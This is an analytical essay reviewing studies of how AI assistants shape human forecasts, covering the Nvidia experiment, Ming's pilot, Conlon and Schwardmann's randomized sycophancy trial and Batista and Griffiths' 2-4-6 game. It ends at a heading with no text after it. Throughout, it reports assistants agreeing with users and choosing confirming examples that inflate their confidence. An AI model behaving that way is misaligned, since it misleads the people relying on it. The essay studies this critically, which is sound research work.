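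Missing news is another possible cause, since the ChatGPT model in the experiment had no real-time market data. Boing Boing's *Harvard: ChatGPT has a "foreign bias" on stock picks* describes a study by Charles C.Y. Wang of Harvard Business School, in which ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek assessed about 5,000 Chinese companies. ChatGPT predicted prices 12.5% higher than DeepSeek did, and its errors were 13% larger. The excess optimism disappeared when the researchers gave ChatGPT Chinese news coverage, much of it negative, that its training data had largely lacked. If missing news affected the Nvidia forecasts in a similar way, a current assistant that can search the web might not have the same effect. But access to news isn't a complete remedy. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, tested four models, including the search-based assistant Perplexity,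 and found that reliance on outdated or invented information was a recurring problem.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues also think that ChatGPT's detailed, confident answers led people to trust it over their own judgement. Managers may be especially prone to this. Batchelder's *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (2026) reports a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, in which a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of other employees. A confident tone is also a poor guide to a chatbot's accuracy. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which chatbots tended to become more overconfident even after doing badly on a task.

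The researchers would need to know what ChatGPT told the executives to show that they gave its answers too much weight. An increase of $5.11 could mean that people fully accepted a forecast about $5 above their own, or that they moved about a tenth of the way towards one $50 above it. The experiment also didn't vary the tone of the answers. The results of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* suggest that executives might have followed a human expert just as readily.

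A related explanation is that access to such a sophisticated tool gave people an illusion of knowledge. The evidence is the increased use of decimals in forecasts, and it has the weaknesses described above.

### Why colleagues went down

The researchers suggest that ChatGPT lacks the "fear of heights" that makes people wary of a soaring price, and that the executives using it had no colleague there to express doubt. Those who talked with colleagues heard different views and didn't want to look naive, so they moderated their forecasts.

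That is plausible, but the average could have fallen without anyone becoming more cautious. Suppose three colleagues start with forecasts of $120, $130 and $170, which average $140. If they settle on the middle forecast, the average falls by $10 because the person with the highest forecast gave it up. A few very high initial forecasts could have produced the whole $2.20 decline in this way.

Pooling can also improve accuracy without any insight into Nvidia. If everyone in a group adopts the group's average forecast, their mean absolute error can't increase. It falls when the price ends between their initial forecasts, because some of their errors cancel out, and stays the same when the price ends above or below them all. The colleagues' improvement therefore depends a little less on luck than the ChatGPT users' decline, and it fits with the gains that forecasting teams made in the Good Judgment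 tournaments. The drop in decimals is more surprising, since discussion among people who agree often makes them more confident.

Colleagues also expect each other to give reasons, whereas the ChatGPT users didn't have to defend their forecasts to anyone. This difference could matter as much as the source of the advice. *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a theoretical model in which managers who use AI as a shortcut under time pressure gradually weaken their judgement, while those who must explain and defend their decisions may strengthen it. A group that used ChatGPT alone and then had to justify its forecasts to colleagues would help separate the effect of having to defend a forecast from the effect of where the advice came from.

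Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend combining AI with human discussion, but no group in their experiment did both. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) reports a closer test of that combination, in which groups of sports fans made forecasts with or without AI agents in the conversation. When choosing between two teams, groups with agents were more accurate than the betting odds implied they would be. They also did better than groups without agents, though the difference was of borderline significance (p = 0.050). Both kinds of group did worse than the odds implied when forecasting whether a total would be over or under a given figure, which the fans seemed to know less about.

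### Optimism is not sycophancy

An assistant that predicts a high price for everyone is biased rather than sycophantic. If ChatGPT had only repeated each user's number, nobody's forecast would have changed, so the $5.11 increase must have come from ChatGPT encouraging people to go further in the direction they already favoured, or from some other source.

In the invented example below, Nvidia's current price is $130, and three executives start with different forecasts. One assistant gives all three a forecast of $145, and each executive moves their own forecast halfway towards it. The other assistant supports each executive's initial forecast.

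| Initial forecast | After hearing $145 | After hearing support for their own view |
|---|---|---|
| $115 | $130 | $110 |
| $135 | $140 | $140 |
| $155 | $150 | $170 |
| Average: $135 | $140 | $140 |

The average forecast rises by $5 in both cases, even though only the second assistant is sycophantic, but the individual forecasts move closer together with shared optimism and further apart with sycophancy. Parra-Moyano and colleagues collected two forecasts from each person, so they could check which pattern their data resemble. The comparison would only be a clue, because people with unusually low or high forecasts often move towards the middle when they reconsider.

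Full chat records would provide a better test because they would show ChatGPT's forecast and whether the user had revealed a view before receiving it, either by stating a number or by asking something like "Why will Nvidia keep rising?" Researchers could then put the same question to the same version of ChatGPT with the user's view removed, and again with the opposite view, repeating each wording many times because the answers vary. If the forecasts stayed equally high, ChatGPT was optimistic regardless of the user, but if they rose and fell with the stated view, it was sycophantic. It could also have been both, for instance if it predicted $10 too much for everyone and another $5 for optimistic users.

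## A pilot in which people used AI to check their own guesses

In a pilot study by the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Vivienne Ming, nine people used an AI model mainly to back up guesses they had already made. Their forecasts were the worst in the study, worse than those of people without AI and worse than if they had answered 50% to every question.

Ming's July 2026 paper is more relevant to the worry about sycophancy than the Nvidia experiment or the trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, because these nine people told the model what they thought and looked to it for support. But the paper doesn't show that the model's agreement caused their bad forecasts. They chose to use AI this way, and Ming didn't measure how much the model agreed with them.

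### Three styles of using a model

Ming ran the experiment in 2025 with students from the University of California, Berkeley. Seventy-eight people worked in teams of three on 30 questions then open on Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on future events. The market's probability for an event is the price of a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. Only some teams had an AI model. Four models also answered the questions alone.

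The teams had an average of six minutes or two for each prediction, depending on which of Ming's accounts is correct. In UC San Diego's *What Skills Do Humans Need to Become Robot Proof*, she says that each team had an hour to make ten predictions, such as the price of oil in six months. In an earlier interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *Top Neuroscientist Says AI Is Making Us DUMBER?*, she said they made 30 predictions in an hour.

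Ming sorted the people who had used AI into three styles after the event, judging by how they had worked with the model. Adopters asked the model for an answer and submitted it, which is deference. Checkers started with a guess and used the model to confirm it. Iterative reasoners argued back and forth with the model: they proposed ideas, the model supplied evidence for or against them, and they revised their view and tried again. (Ming's own names for the three are automators, validators and cyborgs.)

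The table gives each group's average Brier score, multiplied by 100. Lower is better.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Polymarket | 3.5 |
| Iterative reasoners | 3.8 |
| AI models alone | 5.5 |
| Adopters | 10.4 |
| People without AI | 14.7 |
| Always answering 50% | 25.0 |
| Checkers | 31.7 |

The market's score suggests that most of the questions had a clear favourite. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score 3.5 by giving about 96% to the likelier outcome every time. Anyone with a rough idea of what was likely could therefore have easily beaten a score of 25.

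Adopting the model's answer seems to have helped. The adopters scored better than people without AI, and only the checkers scored worse, although Ming says in Worth's *Vivienne Ming Wants to Make You a Cyborg* that both groups performed worse with AI than without it. The adopters did worse than the models alone, with a score nearly twice as high, though Ming describes them as matching the AI. Perhaps they used weaker models than the average of the four, or wrote hasty prompts.

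There is some evidence that the adopters thought less. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI's cyborg problem* that gamma waves, which Ming treats as a sign of mental effort, fell by roughly 40% when students handed a question to the AI and submitted its answer. However, Ming told UC San Diego that she had put the brain-wave monitors on only "a couple of them".

### What a score above 25 implies

The checkers' Brier score of 0.317 is worse than any perfectly calibrated forecaster could get. In Murphy's split of the score, uncertainty can't exceed 0.25 and resolution can only lower the total, so their calibration error must be at least 0.067. That is equivalent to stating probabilities about 26 percentage points away from how often the events happened.

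The score also shows that the checkers' forecasts were too extreme. Write each forecast as 0.5 + d and each outcome as 0.5 + e, where e is 0.5 if the event happened and −0.5 if it didn't. Then:

Brier score = average of d² − 2 × average of (d × e) + 0.25

If the score is above 0.25, the average of d² must be more than twice the average of d × e. Moving every forecast halfway to 50% halves every d. This lowers the score by three-quarters of the original average of d², while the change in the d × e term raises it by less than half of that average, so the score must improve. The checkers would therefore have done better if every forecast had been half as far from 50%, even without learning anything new.

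The next table shows how often someone would have to be wrong to score 31.7, if they were equally confident about every question.

| Confidence in each answer | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 32% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 70% | 57% |

To get this result, a person who was only 70% sure each time would have to be wrong more often than right, which is unlikely on questions with clear favourites. The checkers were probably very sure of themselves and wrong about a third of the time. We would expect this pattern if an agreeable assistant made people more confident in bad guesses, but it could also have other causes.

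### Did the model's agreement do the damage?

Ming thinks agreeable AI assistants can degrade human forecasting. In her Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *Is AI Cannibalizing Human Intelligence?*, she writes that the people who used AI to check their guesses gave it their predictions and asked for supporting evidence. She blames the result on a confirmation bias loop and chatbots' sycophancy.

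But an assistant that supplies supporting evidence on request is following an instruction. An assistant with no tendency to agree with its users would also have produced a one-sided list, just as a search engine does for someone who types "reasons the incumbent will lose". The person who asked may still become overconfident, and a better assistant might add opposing evidence unasked. An assistant that leaves out this evidence has a different fault from one that changes its own forecast to please the user.

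Lichtenberg also writes that the checkers "ignored pushback", so the model must sometimes have disagreed with them. In those conversations, the users' own bias is a better explanation than the assistant's agreeableness, and a more independent assistant might not have helped.

The checkers may also have been poor forecasters to begin with. Suppose a fifth of all people stick to their first guess and score 30 with or without AI, while everyone else scores 11 when working alone. A group without AI would then average 14.8, almost exactly what Ming found. If the group were given a model, this fifth would show up as a separate group, but their forecasts would be no worse than before.

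Ming's definitions of the styles make this problem harder to avoid. The models forecast well, so someone who kept a hasty guess after consulting one was likely to score worse than someone who copied its answer. The gap between checkers and adopters would exist even if the conversations had changed nobody's mind. The comparison with people who had no AI is more informative, since they were also relying on hasty guesses. The checkers' score was more than twice as high as theirs, and higher scores are worse. Either the checkers' initial guesses were unusually bad or their conversations with the AI made those guesses worse.

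Comparing the checkers' first guesses with their final forecasts would help show which. If the first guesses already scored about 30, the model did little harm. If they scored about 15 and the final forecasts were more extreme in the same direction, the conversations probably made the forecasts worse. Chat records could then show whether the model agreed unprompted or because the checkers asked it to.

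### Nine people, perhaps three teams

The nine checkers are a small group and may not have been independent. Ming's essay describes the styles as belonging to teams, whereas her later paper analyses individuals. If whole teams shared a style, the nine could have come from just three teams, and teammates would have heard the same arguments and read the same replies.

If scores within a team of three have a correlation of r, a standard formula shows that nine people provide about as much information as 9 / (1 + 2r) independent people. That is 4.5 people with a correlation of 0.5, and three with a correlation of 1. Any analysis that treats the nine as independent will therefore produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. Ming calls her results preliminary but statistically robust.

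The small number of questions adds more uncertainty. If each person made ten forecasts, being certain and wrong about one event would add ten points to their score, so the 17-point gap between the checkers and the people without AI would equal fewer than two extra such mistakes per person. Several checkers could have made the same mistake about the same event, particularly if they were in the same team. If teams answered different selections from the 30 questions, some may also have had harder ones.

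The pilot is therefore good evidence that something went badly wrong for these nine people, but much weaker evidence that another nine using AI this way would score similarly.

### The people who argued with the model

According to Ming's paper, the iterative reasoners matched or beat the market. Their average score was slightly worse than the market's, at 3.8 against 3.5, which is close enough to count as a match but doesn't show that they beat it. According to the extracts on Slashdot, these teams outperformed the market "on certain questions", but almost any forecaster with a similar overall score would do so. Polymarket's prices are also public, so a team could have matched the market by looking them up, unless the sessions blocked access.

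Three traits distinguished the iterative reasoners: curiosity, perspective-taking (the ability to model how others see things) and intellectual humility. According to the paper, raw cognitive ability did not distinguish them, but in her interviews with Lichtenberg and Worth, Ming also names fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

The link with intellectual humility is not very surprising. Lichtenberg describes it as updating one's beliefs when the machine's answer contradicts them, instead of "digging in or collapsing entirely". Digging in nearly describes the checkers, and collapsing nearly describes the adopters, so the trait and the style overlap. It would be more useful to know whether humility measured in some other setting could predict who will be a checker.

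A person's style may also depend on the assistant. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites an experiment by Camuffo and colleagues in which the design of the AI system determined whether users evaluated its output critically or delegated passively, which affected their confidence. If so, an agreeable assistant could lead some people to use it to check their own guesses when they would have argued with a more independent one.

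Csaszar and colleagues also report a less hopeful result from combining people with AI. They had models and 346 managers predict which of 30 new Kickstarter projects would raise more money. The best model's ranking correlated with the actual ranking at 0.74, no human evaluator exceeded 0.45, and no combination of people and AI beat the best model. This suggests that human input adds little by default, but it doesn't rule out gains from the long arguments that Ming describes, because Csaszar and colleagues treated the combinations as a way of pooling forecasts.

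### A model that wouldn't give answers

Ming gave a separate group a small open-source model that she had trained to withhold answers. It asked questions and challenged the students' reasoning, and they disliked it. Ming told UC San Diego that one complaint was "Stop being Socrates — just tell me the price of oil!"

In this group, 30% of people became iterative reasoners, compared with 21% of those with ordinary models. In interviews, Ming has described the effect as a doubling, but the increase in the paper is less than 50%. Even that increase could easily be due to chance. If each group had 40 people, for example, about 12 people in this group would be iterative reasoners, compared with 8 in the other.

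Withholding the model's forecasts directly addresses deference, because users have no forecast to copy. It may not help people who are checking their own guesses. Someone who wants support for a guess of 80% needs only the model's arguments, and a model that gives no forecasts can still agree with everything the user says. These users would probably benefit more from having the model challenge their guesses.

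Withholding a forecast also deprives users of useful advice when the model forecasts better than they do, which may be part of why the control group did worst in the trial by Schoenegger and colleagues. People who use AI only to confirm a guess are probably missing better advice now than the checkers in Ming's experiment did, because models have become better forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the best AI forecasters with a team of professionals on Metaculus. On a score where zero means a tie, the AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −0.26 in summer 2026.

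Ming's paper says that a preregistered replication, with its methods and analysis fixed in advance, is in preparation. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. To test the effect of checking, the replication would need to assign people to the styles at random. For instance, some could ask the model to support their initial forecast while others ask it for the best case against that forecast. To test the effect of sycophancy, researchers would also need to let people use the model however they like and vary how readily it agrees.

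## An experiment with 1,500 people and two levels of sycophancy

The checkers in Ming's pilot chose how to use the model, so the pilot couldn't show whether the model's agreement had hurt them. Conlon and Schwardmann removed that choice by randomly assigning people to no assistant, an ordinary one or a more sycophantic one.

The ordinary assistant mostly took the user's side, but people who had leaned in opposite directions still ended up closer together after talking to it. They also became slightly more accurate on tasks with a right answer. With the more sycophantic assistant, most of the convergence disappeared, and perhaps much of the accuracy gain. It didn't push people's decisions further apart than having no assistant, but it did make them surer of the side they had started on. In forecasting, someone who becomes surer that an event will happen gives it a higher probability.

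### Thirty tasks and three conditions

In March 2026, the researchers recruited 1,510 American adults through Prolific. Each person did ten tasks, drawn at random from 30 that economists had assembled for an earlier study, so the researchers couldn't pick tasks that suited a particular result. The tasks included splitting $1,000 between savings and shares, deciding how much money to give a stranger, saying what they would pay for coffee, and estimating a tax bill. Seven of the 30 tasks had a right answer.

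After reading about a task and answering two comprehension questions, people pressed one of two buttons to show which way they were leaning. For example, the buttons in the giving task were "Send little or nothing" and "Send a substantial amount". They then either made their decision straight away or talked to one of the two assistants first. Everyone did at least three tasks in each of these three conditions, so the researchers could compare the same person's decisions across conditions.

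Both assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, chosen at random. The ordinary assistant's prompt asked for a friendly conversation with short replies. The more sycophantic assistant's prompt had one extra sentence telling it to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. Conversations lasted two and a half to four minutes. They began with a prewritten message that described the task and stated the user's leaning, and only 14% of people edited it.

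The assistant therefore nearly always had the user's view before it replied, as the model did with Ming's checkers. But the checkers had asked for evidence on their side, while the ready-written message contained no request for support.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 arguments that might come up and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, record which ones the assistant raised. The ordinary assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it. The extra sentence in the prompt increased this difference to 59 points. Of the arguments raised, 62% supported the user's leaning with the ordinary assistant and 77% with the more sycophantic one. Human raters checked a sample of the conversations and agreed with Claude on 79% of the arguments, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

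So the ordinary assistant favoured the user's side, but more than a third of its arguments still went the other way.

### Opposite sides moved closer together

The main measure is the gap in average choice between people who leaned up (towards giving more, for example) and people who leaned down. If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favoured, this gap should grow. The table shows the gap in standard deviations, along with a similar gap in people's certainty. After most tasks, people said how sure they were that the right answer was above or below a fixed value, such as $1.50 in the giving task.

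| Gap between people who leaned up and down | No chat | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| In their certainty that the answer is on the upper side | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap in choices by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, far more than chance would produce. The more sycophantic assistant narrowed it by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a narrowing of about 0.10 to a widening of 0.04, so this assistant probably didn't drive choices far apart on average.

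The size of the convergence depends partly on three tasks that offered only two options, such as whether to cooperate with a partner. When the researchers used how certain people were of their choices in those tasks instead of the choices themselves, the ordinary assistant's effect fell from 0.22 to 0.14, which was still clearly convergence.

The two models also differed greatly, which the averages don't show. With GPT-4o, the gap narrowed by 0.17 under the ordinary prompt and 0.12 under the more sycophantic one, so the extra sentence made little difference. GPT-5.2 was at least as helpful under the ordinary prompt, narrowing the gap by 0.26, but the extra sentence removed that benefit. With it, the gap widened by 0.05, though an increase that small could be chance.

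The second row of the table is more concerning because the more sycophantic assistant widened the gap in certainty by 0.12 standard deviations, or 15%, compared with no chat, and this is unlikely to be chance. Someone deciding how much money to give can become surer that the right amount is above $1.50 without changing the amount, but becoming surer that an event will happen means forecasting a higher probability. If sycophancy affects probability forecasts in the same way, it would push them towards 0 and 1, even though it left most choices in this experiment unchanged.

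### The tasks nearest to forecasting

In the belief-updating task, people gave a probability that had a correct value. One bag holds 60% red marbles and 40% blue, and another holds 40% red and 60% blue. Someone picks a bag, with the mostly blue one twice as likely to be picked, and draws a red marble from it. People had to estimate the probability that it came from the mostly red bag, and could win $3 for being within five percentage points. The answer is 43%:

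(1/3 × 0.6) / (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.4) = 0.43

In this task, an agreeable assistant can support either leaning with a true statement. It can tell someone leaning towards the red bag that this bag is more likely to yield a red marble, or tell someone leaning towards the blue bag that the blue bag was more likely to be picked in the first place. The right answer requires combining the two points.

The stock-forecasting task is closer to the Nvidia experiment. People predicted what $100 invested in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would be worth after three years. They gave a single number between $50 and $200, not a range, and received no reward for accuracy. The researchers did not score the forecasts, and the outcome will not be known until 2029.

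In a third task, people predicted an imaginary company's earnings for the next year, but they had the formula that determined the answer ($84,000). This tests their ability to follow a calculation rather than to judge an uncertain future.

The ordinary assistant didn't significantly widen the gap between opposite sides in any of these three tasks. Only the coffee task showed even marginal evidence of widening, and one such result among 30 tasks could easily be chance. However, each task had only about 170 people per condition. If the tasks were about equally noisy, the margin of error for each was nearly 0.4 standard deviations, almost twice the average effect. Estimates this imprecise couldn't reveal much about forecasting in particular, and Conlon and Schwardmann chart them without printing the numbers.

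### Did confidence rise more than accuracy?

The researchers measured accuracy by absolute error on the seven tasks with a right answer. They also asked people how certain they were that the best answer lay within a small distance of their own. The table shows how each assistant changed these measures compared with no chat, in standard deviations and adjusted for differences between people and between tasks.

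| Change compared with no chat | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Error, tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Certainty, tasks with a right answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |

The ordinary assistant made people both more accurate and more confident. The more sycophantic one increased their confidence by at least as much, but its effect on accuracy is less clear. The 0.04 reduction in error shown in the table is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the adjustments, the reduction is 0.10, which is statistically significant and close to the ordinary assistant's. Neither estimate is evidence that people did worse with the more sycophantic assistant than alone.

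This is the pattern we would expect if sycophancy harmed calibration, but the evidence is weak. On the tasks with a right answer, the differences in accuracy (p = 0.09) and certainty (p = 0.54) between the two assistants could both be due to chance. The more sycophantic assistant clearly made people more certain on the other tasks, but those have no right answer, so we can't check whether that certainty was justified.

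The ordinary assistant's effects on accuracy (0.12) and confidence (0.14) can't be compared directly because they are in different units. The first is a fraction of the spread in people's errors, and the second is a fraction of the spread in their stated certainty. If the spread in certainty were 25 percentage points, for example, a rise of 0.14 would mean people were 3.5 points more certain. This would be justified if 3.5% more of their answers were right and excessive if none were.

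The researchers' data could show which is the case. For each task with a right answer, they know how certain each person was that their answer was within a given distance of the right one, and whether it was. They could average the certainty in each condition and subtract the share of people whose answers were within that distance. The next table shows this calculation with invented numbers.

| | Average certainty | Share who were right | Overconfidence |
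|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Ordinary assistant | 64% | 51% | 13 points |
| More sycophantic assistant | 65% | 47% | 18 points |

Here both assistants make people more confident and more accurate, but the ordinary one reduces overconfidence and the more sycophantic one increases it. Conlon and Schwardmann don't report this comparison. It would be worth making, but with only seven questions, a single question that misled most people could dominate the result.

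### Why a sycophantic assistant could still help

The researchers think the ordinary assistant helped because it gave people useful information. Choices converged more in conversations where the assistant raised a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more checkable facts. On tasks with a right answer, choices also converged more when the assistant mentioned a number close to that answer. Conversation length and the number of questions the assistant asked made no detectable difference.

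Schoenegger and colleagues suggested after their trial that talking to a capable model might help people forecast by getting them to think harder. The new results favour the simpler explanation that people benefit from the facts and numbers they hear. These results don't settle the question, because nearly all the conversations lasted about three minutes, and people who already had doubts may have asked questions that drew out opposing arguments.

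Conlon and Schwardmann also model mathematically how people could learn from an assistant they know is flattering them. Suppose two people forecast that a share will reach $140 and $120, and the assistant's honest estimate is $130. It adds $5 to please the optimist and subtracts $5 to please the pessimist, so they hear $135 and $125. If both expect $5 of flattery, they can correct for it and recover the $130 estimate. If they then move halfway towards $130, their forecasts become $135 and $125, halving the gap between them.

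The table shows what happens if they still expect $5 of flattery but the assistant gives them more.

| Actual flattery | What they hear | After undoing $5 | Final forecasts | Gap (initially $20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $135 and $125 | $130 and $130 | $135 and $125 | $10 |
| $10 | $140 and $120 | $135 and $125 | $137.50 and $122.50 | $15 |
| $15 | $145 and $115 | $140 and $120 | $140 and $120 | $20 |
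| $20 | $150 and $110 | $145 and $115 | $142.50 and $117.50 | $25 |

In general, the gap changes by:

w × [2 × (actual flattery − expected flattery) − initial gap]

Here w is the weight people give to the advice after discounting it, and it is 0.5 in the table. People move apart only if the unexpected part of the flattery is more than half the initial gap. The ordinary assistant's results look like the first row, and the more sycophantic assistant's results look like the third, where the unexpected flattery cancels out the benefit of the information.

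If this is right, a sudden increase in sycophancy, such as the one in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, is more dangerous than a steady level that people have learned to expect. People new to AI would also be at greater risk, and there is some evidence for this. The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap by 0.29 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, but by only 0.07 among the rest.

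However, the regular users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight, which also increases convergence in the model. And people who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI converged no more than anyone else, although we might expect them to be the most likely to discount it. Perhaps few people consciously correct for flattery, and most just respond to the mix of arguments they hear. Telling some participants in advance how sycophantic their assistant is would help separate these explanations.

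The experiment also tested only two levels of sycophancy, so it can't show at what level choices would start to diverge. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are running a multi-stage experiment on how people respond to different levels, including whether the best level varies between users.

### Experts, other models and users' preferences

Most experts did not predict the convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, recruited through mailing lists in economics, psychology and human-computer interaction. About 85% correctly predicted that the ordinary assistant would be sycophantic. But 82% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push the choices of people on opposite sides further apart, and only 10% predicted convergence as large as Conlon and Schwardmann found. Only six of the 249 predicted both main results, that the assistant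 would bring people together and that more sycophancy would weaken this effect. Many of the others who predicted convergence thought that sycophancy would backfire, for example because people would notice it and reconsider.

The surprise might be less relevant if the ordinary assistant were unusually low in sycophancy, so the researchers sent the 60 ready-written opening messages (one for each leaning in each task) to 102 other models from 17 companies. The ordinary assistant was about as sycophantic as the average model, and the more sycophantic one far exceeded all 102. The researchers found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

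This comparison covers only a model's first reply to a new user. An assistant that has talked to someone for months may have much more information about what that person wants to hear, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a matching user profile increased inappropriate agreement. A forecaster who returns to the same question every week could therefore encounter more sycophancy than the participants did.

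Users didn't seem to want the more sycophantic assistant. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. These differences are tiny, but they give companies little reason to make assistants more sycophantic. They don't show whether people would prefer an assistant with no sycophancy, since no one in the experiment used one. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, however, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy increased people's desire to keep using a model when they were discussing their own conflicts with others.

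### Convergence is not calibration

Convergence means that people disagree less, which can happen whether their forecasts get better or worse. Suppose two people put the chance that a bill will pass at 30% and 70%. If an assistant moves them to 45% and 55%, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 10. If it moves them to 85% and 90%, the gap shrinks to 5, but both forecasts are badly overconfident if only 60% of such bills pass. Someone who measured only convergence would count this shared bad advice as a success.

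Moving people closer together can also remove useful differences. If the person at 70% knows from speaking to several legislators that they support the bill, being talked down to 55% makes that forecast worse. People in the experiment had little private information to lose because the tasks gave everyone the same description, but forecasters of real events often have some.

Overconfidence can even make people converge more. In the model, a careful user allows for variation in flattery from one reply to the next. Suppose a forecaster's own price forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of $10. The assistant's honest estimates have errors of about $7, and its flattery varies by about $7 around its average. Together, these two sources of error have a standard deviation of about $10. Once she subtracts the average flattery, the advice is therefore about as reliable as her own forecast,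 and she should give it half the weight.

If she subtracts the average but forgets that flattery varies, she will think the advice is more reliable than it is and give it two-thirds of the weight. Two people who make this mistake and start $20 apart will end up about $7 apart, compared with $10 for careful users, but their 90% intervals will contain the price only about 80% of the time.

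## How agreement raises confidence without adding information

Batista and Griffiths used a guessing game to test their claim that selective but true replies make people overconfident, and they explained the effect mathematically. Their argument also applies to forecasting, where it gives a rough idea of how much an assistant can agree with its user before the agreement does more harm than good.

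### A guessing game with chosen examples

The game is a version of one that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to guess the rule. In this version, the rule is that all three numbers are even. A player who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will take it as confirmation, although the numbers also fit the true rule.

Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play three rounds with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each round, players saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, and the chatbot supplied the other two sequences. The table shows results for four of the chatbot's five versions.

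| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default (no instructions about choosing) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Players with the default chatbot were a fifth as likely to find the rule as players who saw random sequences, a gap of 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0). The default group did about as badly as players whose chatbot was instructed to fit their guesses. Batista and Griffiths call these two groups statistically equivalent, but their test allowed for a difference of up to 11.9 points, twice the default group's discovery rate.

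The fifth version had instructions to praise the player's thinking but none about choosing sequences, and 11.8% of the players who used it found the rule. Those players did no worse than players using the default version, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than a flattering tone.

Showing players sequences that contradicted their guess helped less than showing them random ones, perhaps because a contradicting sequence can still fit another guess that is too narrow. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two" but still fits "even numbers going up", while a random sequence such as 40-6-18 rules out both.

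The confidence ratings allow a rough check of calibration. Average confidence in the random group fell by 56.8 points on a 100-point scale, so it must have started at 56.8 or higher and ended at 43.2 or lower. Since 29.5% of that group were right, they were at most about 14 points overconfident at the end. Players gave their first rating before the chatbot had chosen anything, so the default group should have started at a similar level. If so, its confidence ended at 62 or higher when only 5.9% of its players were right, which made them at least 56 points overconfident.

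Perhaps because the sequences frustrated them, 16.1% of the random group dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot fitted their guesses. The dropouts can't explain the results. If all of the missing people had kept their initial confidence, average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points. If a similar share gave no final guess and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

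It is less clear that the default chatbot was sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request to verify it. If so, the chatbot was trying to follow instructions, as the model may have been with Ming's checkers. Either way, the effect is the same on a user who takes the examples as a fair sample.

### Why the examples teach nothing

In the derivation by Batista and Griffiths, the user is perfectly rational except that she doesn't know how the assistant chooses its examples. She holds several hypotheses and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h). She tells the assistant one of them, h\*, which she picks with probability p(h\*). An unbiased assistant would ignore h\* and draw its next example, d, from the world. A sycophantic assistant instead draws an example that would be typical if h\* were true. The user then updates by Bayes' rule as if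 the example had come from the world.

Averaged over the hypotheses she might state and the examples she might get, her new belief in h is:

Σ<sub>d</sub> [p(d|h) p(h) / Σ<sub>h′</sub> p(d|h′) p(h′)] × [Σ<sub>h\*</sub> p(d|h\*) p(h\*)] = Σ<sub>d</sub> p(d|h) p(h) = p(h)

The sum in the denominator is how often she expects to see example d, and the sum in the second bracket is how often the assistant supplies it. They are equal, so they cancel, and her average belief doesn't change. The true state of the world doesn't appear in the formula, so the examples can't bring her closer to it.

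Suppose 1,000 forecasters each give an incumbent a 70% chance of winning, and incumbents in this position do win 70% of the time. Good late polls appear for 9 in 14 incumbents who go on to win and 1 in 6 who go on to lose. 700 forecasters tell the assistant they expect a win, and 300 say they expect a loss. The assistant gives each forecaster the kind of poll that would be typical if that forecaster were right.

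| | Get a good poll | Get a bad poll |
|---|---|---|
| 700 who said "win" | 450 | 250 |
| 300 who said "loss" | 50 | 250 |
| Forecast after seeing the poll | 90% | 50% |

If the polls were a fair sample, 450 of every 500 good polls would belong to winners, so a forecaster who takes a good poll at face value should move to 90%. By the same reasoning, a bad poll should move her to 50%. Half the forecasters end up at 90% and half at 50%, so their average forecast is still 70%.

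If they continue for many rounds, each forecaster drifts towards certainty. About 700 of them end up near 100% and about 300 near 0%, and the average forecast still hasn't changed.

The average stays unchanged only if people state each outcome in proportion to how likely they think it is, which is unrealistic. Someone who thinks a win is 70% likely will usually say that she expects a win. If all 1,000 people did so, the average would rise to about 76% after one round and approach 100% after many. Either way, repeated agreement makes people certain without giving them new evidence.

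### What this costs in Brier score

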